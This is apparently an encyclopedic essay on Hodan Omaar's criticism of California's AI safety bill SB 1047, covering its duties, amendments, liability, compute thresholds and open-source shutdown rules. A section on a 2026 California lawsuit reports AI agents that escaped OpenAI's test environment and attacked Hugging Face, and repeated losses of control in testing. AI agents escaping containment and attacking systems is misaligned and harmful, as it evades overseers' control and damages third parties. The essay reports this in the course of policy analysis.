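# Hodan Omaar's critique of California's SB 1047

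## The bill, its critic and the two positions

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. The legislature gave it final approval at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (the February version had "Systems" instead of "Models"). A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model that might have dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

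Hodan Omaar, who then worked on AI policy at the Center for Data Innovation, criticized the bill on 20 February 2024, thirteen days after its introduction. In *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, Omaar argued that developers could not carry out the bill's duties and that federal agencies already had the problem under control. Legislators amended the bill ten times after the article appeared, and they rewrote or removed several of the provisions that Omaar had singled out. The article's criticisms may therefore be right about the original bill but not apply to the version that reached Newsom.

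### Harms and duties

The bill dealt with catastrophes. The text of February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), rests on the idea of a "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to bring about certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The harms were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
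- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage or more, in one incident or several related ones;
- damage of $500 million or more by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would break the criminal law if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety of similar severity.

A capability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. A developer therefore had to consider what skilled people might modify the model to do, as well as how it behaved at release.

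People also disagreed about which harms the bill should address. Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, gave an overview of the debate in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) on 11 September, eighteen days before the veto. He reports that the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren thought the bill favoured hypothetical risks over demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those. Omaar did not press Lofgren's objection. Her February article describes the dangers much as Wiener did and focuses on the remedy.

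The duties fell on developers of covered models (roughly, models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) and on operators of the large computing clusters where such training happens. Under the February text a developer had to:

- decide before training whether it could make a positive safety determination, which is a finding that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, and certify any such finding to the state;
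- failing that, protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- be able to carry out a full shutdown of the model promptly;
- implement all "covered guidance", a category that took in official guidance, outside standards and industry best practices;
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, review it every year and give the state a copy;
- hold back from training the model while an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained;
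- test the finished model to see whether a positive safety determination was now possible;
- if it was not, put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and hold back from release if the risk was still unreasonable;
- certify compliance each year over the signature of a senior officer;
- report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours;
- publish a uniform price list for commercial access;
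- leave employees free to report violations to the state's Attorney General.

A developer that made a reasonable positive safety determination before training was exempt from most of the list, which is why so much of the early argument was about whether any developer could make one.

The bill placed fewer duties on cluster operators. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer meant to deploy such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to publish its prices and be able to shut down promptly in an emergency.

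The bill would have let the Attorney General sue in civil court for penalties, damages, a shutdown or, where there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, deletion of the model. It would also have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. The division would have received the certifications, issued guidance, accredited outside auditors and advised the Attorney General about possible violations, but it would have had no power to bring cases itself. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature funded it.

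### From introduction to veto

The Senate amended the bill five times between 20 March and 16 May. It passed the bill on 21 May, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The vote was 32 to 1, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

The Assembly then amended it five more times, on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the official digests of successive versions, shows that the August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. Developers now had to submit a statement of compliance to the Attorney General instead of a certification under penalty of perjury. The amendments also moved the start of yearly outside audits from 2028, the date in an earlier version, to 2026.

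The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records 48 votes for the bill and 16 against on 28 August. It lists 77 members as present that morning, so 13 of them did not vote on the bill. The Senate had to approve the Assembly's changes and did so the next day. Newsom then had until the end of September to decide.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the enrolled bill, the final text sent to Newsom, kept the general design but changed most of the operative provisions. It dropped the positive safety determination and required every developer of a covered model to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, publish a redacted safety and security protocol, and assess the model before using or releasing it. The shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

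The enrolled bill also changed the list of harms. It added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct categories, where the February text had only the $500 million threshold. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from software that included a model if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do harm.

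### Omaar and the Center

The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology policy think tank. ITIF's staff profile, *Hodan Omaar*, describes Omaar as a former senior policy manager who focused on AI policy at the Center. The latest publication on the profile is dated 26 April 2026.

Omaar made the case against SB 1047 in the article of 20 February 2024 and returned to its themes in later articles on other state laws. "California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right", published on 3 October 2025, is about SB 53, the narrower transparency law that California passed in place of the vetoed bill. In an article of 7 January 2026 on New York's AI safety law, Omaar again objected to state-by-state rules.

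ITIF's summary of the 2025 article names incident reporting and whistleblower protections as constructive parts of SB 53. SB 1047 contained versions of both when it was introduced, but Omaar's February 2024 article mentions neither. Omaar may have come to support these measures later, or may never have objected to them. The omission suggests that Omaar objected to particular duties, and to a state imposing them, more than to obligations on developers in general.

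### What each side held

Omaar argued that the bill gave developers two ways to comply and that both were nearly impossible. A developer could certify before training that its model would lack hazardous capabilities, which meant predicting how a model would perform before it existed. Otherwise it had to meet nine further requirements, which Omaar called "entirely impractical". Omaar's examples were a full shutdown covering every copy and derivative of the model, and a duty to implement guidance from federal and state bodies, standards organisations and the wider industry. Omaar described the combined effect of these requirements and the bill's rules for data centres as "a series of kill switches for dangerous AI". Omaar expected the bill to slow AI development in California, encourage other states to write their own rules, and tempt companies to leave. Omaar considered this harm unnecessary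 because the Commerce Department had already set up a national AI Safety Institute under President Biden's executive order, and the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was gathering views on safety standards. Omaar argued that a single national standard overriding state law would work better.

Wiener and the bill's sponsors argued that it would make AI companies' safety promises binding. The large laboratories had acknowledged serious risks and made what Wiener called "admirable commitments" to monitor and reduce them, but he argued that such commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". In a statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wrote that the past decade had shown what happens when a new technology grows without anyone evaluating its risks. The bill was meant to apply that lesson to the most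 powerful AI systems while there was still time. Its supporters thought Congress was too paralysed to be worth waiting for, and the sponsors added that the danger might arrive quickly. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

The committee's staff made the same case more bluntly in June. They wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures which developers "already claim to implement". That is a fair answer to the charge of impracticality, but it applies to a later version of the bill. By June the staff's summary of the duties no longer included the instruction to implement all covered guidance, and the committee was removing what remained of the exemption for models that developers could declare safe in advance. Nobody had promised to do everything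 in the February version. A voluntary commitment to test a model is much less demanding than a duty to follow every best practice that relevant experts commonly recognise.

The staff also replied to the fear of a kill switch, which Omaar had helped to voice. They wrote that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models under their own control, and that models people downloaded would contain no permanent off switch. The phrase "kill switch" also appears, without criticism, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, which uses it to explain the developer's shutdown duty.

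SB 1047 had many supporters and opponents by the end. Its three sponsors (in California, outside groups that put their names behind a bill) were the advocacy organisations Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they listed among the bill's supporters more than 70 academic researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, and several large unions, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, proposed amendments, saw some of them adopted and then judged the bill good on balance. Kohler reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, along with many industry associations, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former House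 Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

The sponsors' statement does not mention Omaar, and the only critic of the bill it names is Newsom. Backers and committee staff replied to arguments, many of which Omaar shared with the companies and trade associations. OpenAI, for instance, also held that national security risks were a matter for the federal government.

The two sides were closer on federal legislation than their language suggests. According to Kohler, Wiener told people he would welcome strong federal legislation that overrode SB 1047, so both he and Omaar would have preferred a good national law to a Californian one. They disagreed about whether one was coming. Omaar wrote that Wiener was "wrong" to think federal action unlikely, and pointed to the AI Safety Institute and to NIST's consultations. But those agencies were preparing standards under an executive order. Wiener's complaint, in his statement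 on the day of the veto, was that the companies faced no binding restrictions, and Congress passed none in 2024.

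## Certifying safety before training, and liability for harm

Omaar's central argument was that developers could neither certify a model's safety before training nor meet the nine requirements that applied if they didn't certify it. Much of this was a fair reading of the bill's February text. But Omaar left out a third way to comply, and misread how the bill assigned liability when warning that developers could face a felony charge over harms they had not foreseen.

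### Predicting a model's abilities

To make a positive safety determination under the February text of SB 1047, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or even came close to having, a hazardous capability, after allowing a margin for safety. As a shortcut, Section 22603(a) let a developer make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had such a determination, or than a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

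Omaar used the shortcut as an example of the forecasting that certification required. The objection is sound for a company trying to build the best model in the world. It hopes to beat every earlier model, so the shortcut would not help it, and the general test concerns abilities that nobody has measured. The shortcut suited companies some way behind the leaders, which could reasonably expect a new model to score below an existing one.

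But the bill did not require developers to make the prediction. A developer that could not certify its model's safety had to meet the nine requirements from which certification would have exempted it. It could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained.

Omaar backed the objection with a line from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, 2023), which says that it is very difficult to predict what capabilities will emerge and that developers are unsure even about existing systems. But *Frontier AI Regulation* treats the unexpected appearance of dangerous capabilities as a reason to regulate. It also argues that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that capabilities spread widely. It calls for governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and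 enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Licensing would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards that include assessing a model's risks before deployment, letting outsiders examine the model, and monitoring it after release. Testing a finished model avoids the forecasting that Omaar objected to. Their paper therefore supports moving the bill's main safety judgement to a later stage, but not leaving developers without legal duties.

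### Nine requirements and a third route

Section 22603(b) contained nine requirements, as Omaar wrote. Five concerned a single document, the safety and security protocol. The other four required developers to have cybersecurity protections, be able to carry out a full shutdown, follow covered guidance, and refrain from training while the risk was unreasonable.

The regime was shorter than the number nine suggests, but the protocol alone was demanding. Before training began, it had to specify the tests and the results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Omaar does not mention this requirement, although it called for some of the same foresight as certification.

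Omaar's best example was the duty to implement all covered guidance. Omaar admitted that some readers might find this interpretation pessimistic, but it is close to the text. It overstates one detail, since only "applicable" guidance from NIST counted. The clause on best practices had no such limit and included the safety practices and testing procedures of developers of comparable models. A competitor's new precaution could therefore become everyone's legal duty, and the bill gave no rule for choosing between conflicting practices.

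The problem was larger than Omaar noticed, because the February text also told developers to incorporate all covered guidance when making the determination before training. A developer therefore could not avoid the guidance by choosing to certify.

The two-option account omits section 22603(c), which covered tests of the finished model. If the results justified a positive safety determination, the nine requirements stopped applying, and the developer had to send the state its reasoning, methods and results no later than 30 days after release. This is much more reasonable than asking a developer to certify safety before training, because the developer has a real model to measure.

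This third route weakens Omaar's argument but doesn't defeat it. A developer had to satisfy the nine requirements, including the one on covered guidance, before it could train the model and run the tests. But if the model turned out to be harmless, the heavier regime was temporary.

### Commercial release and data centres

Omaar also complained that further complicated rules would make a model hard to commercialise, but did not specify them. Two sets of rules in the bill fit this description. One, section 22603(d), covered the release of models that still lacked a positive safety determination, so a model that passed its tests was exempt. It required developers to adopt safeguards, to make harmful actions traceable to the model and its user as far as reasonably possible, and to set conditions for people who built derivative models.

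The duty to publish uniform prices applied to every covered model on sale, whether or not it was safe, and would have made private discounts difficult. The rule had no obvious connection with catastrophic risk, and even supporters of the bill disliked it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, which explains and defends the August version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the rule out of place and welcomed its removal.

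Data centre operators had to check customers' business purpose, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, and confirm the information every year. Omaar described this as monitoring customers who might be training "foundation models", a much wider category than the bill's "covered models". The duty applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at full capacity, such a cluster would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that defined a covered model, and few customers buy computing power on that scale.

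The clause contained a drafting error. It required the operator to assess whether the customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, although the trigger for the duty was enough computing power to train one.

### The felony claim

Omaar's most serious charge was that the Frontier Model Division could "seemingly" hold a developer liable for a felony if other people used its model in harmful ways that the developer could not have predicted. The felony was perjury, because a developer that made a positive safety determination before training had to certify it under penalty of perjury.

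Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury by willfully making, under oath or penalty of perjury, a material statement they know is false. The maximum sentence is four years. Under section 125, making an unqualified statement without knowing it to be true is equivalent to making a statement one knows is false. This gives Omaar's worry some basis, because a developer that certified without qualification that its untrained model was harmless would be asserting something it could not know.

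The bill required a developer to certify only that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, and to specify its basis for thinking so. A developer that honestly set out its evidence would not commit perjury if its conclusion later proved wrong. A stranger's misuse of the model might show that the developer had been mistaken, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the developer knew when it signed. The Frontier Model Division could not have prosecuted anyone.

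The real exposure was civil. Under section 22603(h), a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination still owed all the duties it had skipped. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing, and a risk counted as foreseeable if one of these had already identified it:

- another developer of a comparable model;
- the federal AI Safety Institute or the Frontier Model Division;
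- an independent standards or testing organisation that either body had cited.

On the natural reading, a developer was not responsible for dangers that nobody had found. But the section had two defects that Omaar could have criticized. Foreseeability depended on what others knew when the developer released the model, which might be long after the developer had certified it. Another developer's findings also counted even if they were unpublished, so a company could have broken the law by overlooking a risk that only a rival's private tests had revealed.

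Legislators addressed part of this criticism within a month of Omaar's article. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill's 20 March version protected a developer that made a good-faith error. The developer had to report the error within 30 days of completing training and stop operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

### What a violation would have cost

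The February bill capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and for any later violation at 30 percent. For a model that cost $100 million on that measure:

- first violation: 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million;
- later violation: 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million.

A court could also award damages. The February text did not make the penalties conditional on harm, and it said that the Attorney General "shall" sue if there was reasonable cause to believe someone was violating the law. A developer could therefore have owed up to $10 million for failing to follow a piece of covered guidance, even if its model caused no harm. This is a stronger reason for concern about liability than the felony claim.

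### What the amendments changed

By June the pre-training certification was called the "limited duty exemption". The think tank R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* criticized it in terms close to Omaar's, saying it required developers to "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. The letter also warned of criminal liability for actions beyond developers' control. "Guarantee" overstates the requirement, because the exemption was optional and depended on what a developer could reasonably exclude. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption in June.

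The remaining large changes came in August, when the bill was before the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic had sent legislators a letter offering support if they amended the bill, and Mowshowitz reports that many of the changes followed its suggestions. The table compares the February text with the enrolled bill on the points Omaar raised and on penalties.

| Subject | February text | Enrolled bill |
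|---|---|---|
| Judging safety | Certification before training exempts the developer from most duties | No certification before training; the developer assesses the model before using or releasing it |
| Perjury | Applies to the certificate made before training | No perjury clause; a senior officer signs a yearly statement of compliance |
| Outside guidance | Implement all of it | Consider best practices and applicable guidance |
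| Penalties for breaking the safety duties | Available without harm | Only for harm to people or property, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Pricing | Uniform public price list | No rule |
| Data-centre checks | Identify customers, keep records, be able to shut down | Similar duties, with fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation |

The amendments met Omaar's objection to forecasting by abolishing the certificate. This also removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model now owed the full set of duties. The amendments made those duties lighter by requiring "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of the earlier "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. A court judging that care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar companies' protocols, and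 how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Developers no longer had to copy all of other companies' practices, which now served as evidence of what was reasonable.

Supporters disagreed about how much the bill had lost. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that backed the bill, says in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the Attorney General could now seek only an injunction, and only after a catastrophic event. But the final text listed injunctions separately from penalties and did not make them depend on harm, so the Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. The February text did the reverse, allowing penalties without harm but reserving injunctions for cases of harm or imminent threat.

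Some of Omaar's complaints still applied after the bill was amended. Developers still had to write a protocol before training that described how they would test a model they had not yet built. The data-centre duties stayed, although legislators corrected "deploy" to "train". Mowshowitz thought these checks inexpensive and necessary. Reasonable care is also an uncertain standard for a technology with few settled practices. Mowshowitz, who defended the standard, conceded that it means "whatever judges and juries decide it means".

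Wiener's main reply on liability was that developers already faced it. According to Consumer Watchdog, he argued that people could sue them under ordinary tort law, and that the bill might help companies avoid lawsuits by making their systems safer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists the relevant existing law, section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. If Wiener was right, defeating the bill would not free developers from liability for harm.

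### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit in November 2026 bears on that argument. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that there were about 700 agents.

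The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. Both long predate frontier AI. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, and to make each of two defendants pay $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. One defendant would have to commit 4,000 violations to owe $10 million, the most that the February version of SB 1047 allowed for a first violation with a model that cost $100 million. The total would depend largely on how the court counted violations.

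An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta's claims remain allegations, so the case shows that California can sue a developer under general law, but not whether it can win.

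In the complaint, the Attorney General also states that OpenAI knew its models do not behave predictably, and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General treats unpredictability as a reason for stronger containment, much as Anderljung and colleagues did, whereas Omaar thought it made liability unfair.

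Existing law has given the state less help in finding out what happened. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that Wiener called that a mistake.

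SB 1047 would have addressed some of this. The enrolled bill required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, a condition that many of the 80 incidents might not have met. It also required developers to assess a model before using it, but not while they were still training or reasonably evaluating it, as OpenAI was doing in July. Starting before training began, developers would have had to secure a covered model, write and follow a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down.

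## Compute thresholds and open-source developers

Nearly every duty in SB 1047 depended on whether a model counted as a covered model. In a February 2024 article, Omaar criticised the wording of that definition but did not object to using computing power as a legal trigger or mention open-source models. The Center raised objections about compute thresholds and open-source models in October 2024, after the veto, in comments on a federal rule. Other critics objected to SB 1047 itself on open-source grounds.

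### The February definition

Under the text that the State of California published in February, a model was covered if it met any one of three tests:

- **Compute:** its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations "in 2024".
- **Benchmarks:** people could reasonably expect it to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models.
- **General capability:** it fell below "the relevant threshold" on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

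The bill's compute threshold was well above the compute used to train existing models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. A cluster of the size the bill regulated would need longer to reach the threshold than the eleven and a half days calculated earlier, because real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, the run would take 10^6 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

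Omaar called the general-capability test "largely unintelligible" because the bill did not define its terms. The criticism is fair, since the bill gave no benchmark or score for the test. Omaar guessed that the test was meant for models that used less compute but performed as well as the best, but the benchmark test, which Omaar's summary leaves out, already covered those. The general-capability test was more likely aimed at a model that did badly on one benchmark but was just as capable overall.

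Omaar did not mention a flaw in the bill's benchmark test. The test seems to have been whether a model performed similarly to one trained with 10^26 operations. No such model was known to exist in 2024, so developers would have had to compare theirs with a hypothetical one. The first model trained with that much compute in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

The compute test was also badly drafted. The words "in 2024", read literally, limited the test to models trained before the bill could take effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said in April that the drafters had left the words in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

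### The Center's case for performance thresholds

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed that companies report on their large AI models and computing clusters. The reports would cover who owned and possessed a model's weights (the numerical values it learns in training) and how the company protected them. Compute would determine which models a company had to report.

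The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* accept that the government would benefit from this information, but call compute "a poor measure of AI model risk". A model trained with a lot of compute might be harmless, while a smaller, better-performing one might be dangerous. The Center wanted performance-based thresholds that officials would revise as capabilities and risks changed. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, which is in the same department as the Bureau, had drafted guidelines that assessed risk by capability. The Center filed the comments in its own name, but they cite comments Omaar wrote for the institute in September on this point.

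Omaar's complaint in February is compatible with this proposal because it was about an undefined performance test, not performance tests in general. But the Center's comments don't specify a benchmark, a score or who would do the testing, so a rule based on them would have needed the same definitions that Omaar found missing from SB 1047.

Timing is another source of tension. In February, Omaar thought it unreasonable to make developers predict a model's performance before training it. The BIS rule applied to companies planning a large model as well as those already developing one. Under a performance threshold, a company planning a model would have to forecast its performance to know whether it must report. If the company instead reported after finishing the model, the government would lose its early warning.

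### Compute as a first filter

This timing problem is one of the main arguments for compute thresholds. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, developers can use a model's design and the amount of data to estimate compute before training, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Capability tests give reliable results only once the model exists. There is also no agreed standard for these tests, developers can train a model to get a particular score, and tests can miss dangerous abilities. The article therefore recommends using compute to select models for scrutiny and capability tests to assess them.

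Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in autumn 2024 after Newsom had questioned size-based rules, adds that without a compute filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which many startups could not afford. This is a good reply to people who want to regulate only on the basis of such tests. It is less effective against the Center, which was discussing a reporting rule. Companies routinely run ordinary benchmarks and could report the scores cheaply, although the scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

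The case against compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to use less compute. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that compute costs money, so companies try to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to. If officials keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, it will apply only to the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones build models with the same abilities below it. If officials leave it unchanged, cheaper computing will bring much of the industry above it.

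*The Role of Compute Thresholds* concedes much of this. It cites research finding that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute every nine months would. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in log2(10) × 9 ≈ 30 months, so performance that required 10^26 operations in February 2024 would require about 10^25 by August 2026. In response, the article proposes letting regulators update the threshold.

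### The cost floor

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would rise only with inflation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives two reasons for an adjustable compute threshold. Models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause the harms described in the bill, and models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless.

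The cost floor protected small developers. Mozilla (2024) warned, in a letter of 8 August signed with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, that startups, researchers and academic institutions would soon pass the compute threshold. The floor would still exempt most of them, because few can spend $100 million on one training run.

But the $100 million threshold also made efficient models harder to regulate. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halves, the same run costs $50 million, and a developer must use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applies. The legislature had also deleted both performance tests. This removed the clause that Omaar found unintelligible, but also the only part of the definition that could cover a model trained with less compute. The amendments therefore addressed Omaar's February objection but strengthened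 the Center's October one.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch AI estimates that only two exceeded 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

Two 2025 forecasts support the prediction that a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

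There is now good evidence that the 10^26-operation threshold also misses capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that reliance on the threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation.

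The largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's claim is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models using more.

McCandlish still wants a compute threshold, but a lower one. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the figure that the European Union's AI Act already uses. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as self-serving. The disadvantage is that regulators would have more models to deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

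The state agency could have lowered SB 1047's compute threshold to 10^25 operations in 2027, but the bill would still have exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a model trained with 10^25 would cost $10 million and remain exempt.

### Full shutdown and downloaded models

Open-source developers were more worried about the requirement that they be able to carry out a full shutdown of a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot shut those copies down.

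The bill's February text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and "all copies and derivative models" on every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Omaar mentioned the copies and derivatives but left out the words about custody and control, words that might have limited the duty considerably.

The bill's shutdown requirement referred to "a person" without saying which person, so it is unclear how far the requirement was limited. If "a person" meant the developer, the developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it held. But the bill defined "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so the phrase could also mean anyone with a copy. Derivative models included unmodified copies and combinations of a model with other software, so on this broader reading a developer would have needed a way to switch off a product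 that a stranger had built from a downloaded model.

Ben Brooks (2024), head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, explained in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* why developers could not shut down every copy of an open model. He noted that people had downloaded Meta's open Llama 3 model more than eight million times in the previous month, and that no developer could take back files held by millions of people. On the broader reading, a developer could therefore release a covered model openly only if it had made a positive safety determination, which ended the shutdown duty.

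Wiener had tried to reassure open-source developers from the start. His press release said the bill would create an advisory council to support safe open-source AI. Under the February text, the council would write guidelines for evaluating models and advise on incentives such as tax credits. That text did not exempt open-source models from any of the safety duties.

Legislators then narrowed the shutdown duty in stages. By June the bill excluded models obtained under a licence available without negotiation or the licensor's discretion, as open-source licences generally are. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret. The Assembly committee replaced it with simpler wording, and its staff explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. In the enrolled bill, the duty covered only training and the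 models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which fully answered the objection about downloaded copies. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

In its October comments on the BIS rule, the Center raised a related problem: people sometimes develop open-source models together, informally and across borders, so it may be unclear who owns or possesses the result. The Center argued that these contributors may be unable to handle the paperwork and that a reporting duty could discourage them from taking part. It asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models but did not say how.

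The Center's point about ownership is weak for models this large. Companies trained all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, including the open ones, and a company that pays for a training run can say who owns the model. Its point about possession is stronger, because a developer cannot list everyone who has downloaded its weights.

### Responsibility for modified copies

The amendments left open-source developers with the harder problem of how far they were responsible for what other people did to their models. The enrolled bill prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers therefore had to consider how strangers might fine-tune the model (train it further on new data).

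Brooks argued that this amounted to a guarantee that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after spending $10 million modifying it. That overstates the duty, because the enrolled bill required reasonable care and counted a $500 million loss only if it happened in one of the ways it listed. But Brooks was right that a developer who gives away a model's weights has much less control over misuse than one who runs the model on its own servers.

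The bill did transfer responsibility to people who modified a model heavily. In the enrolled version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The committee's staff doubted that the original developer could ensure the model's safety after fine-tuning up to that compute limit, which was nearly a third of the compute needed to train a covered model.

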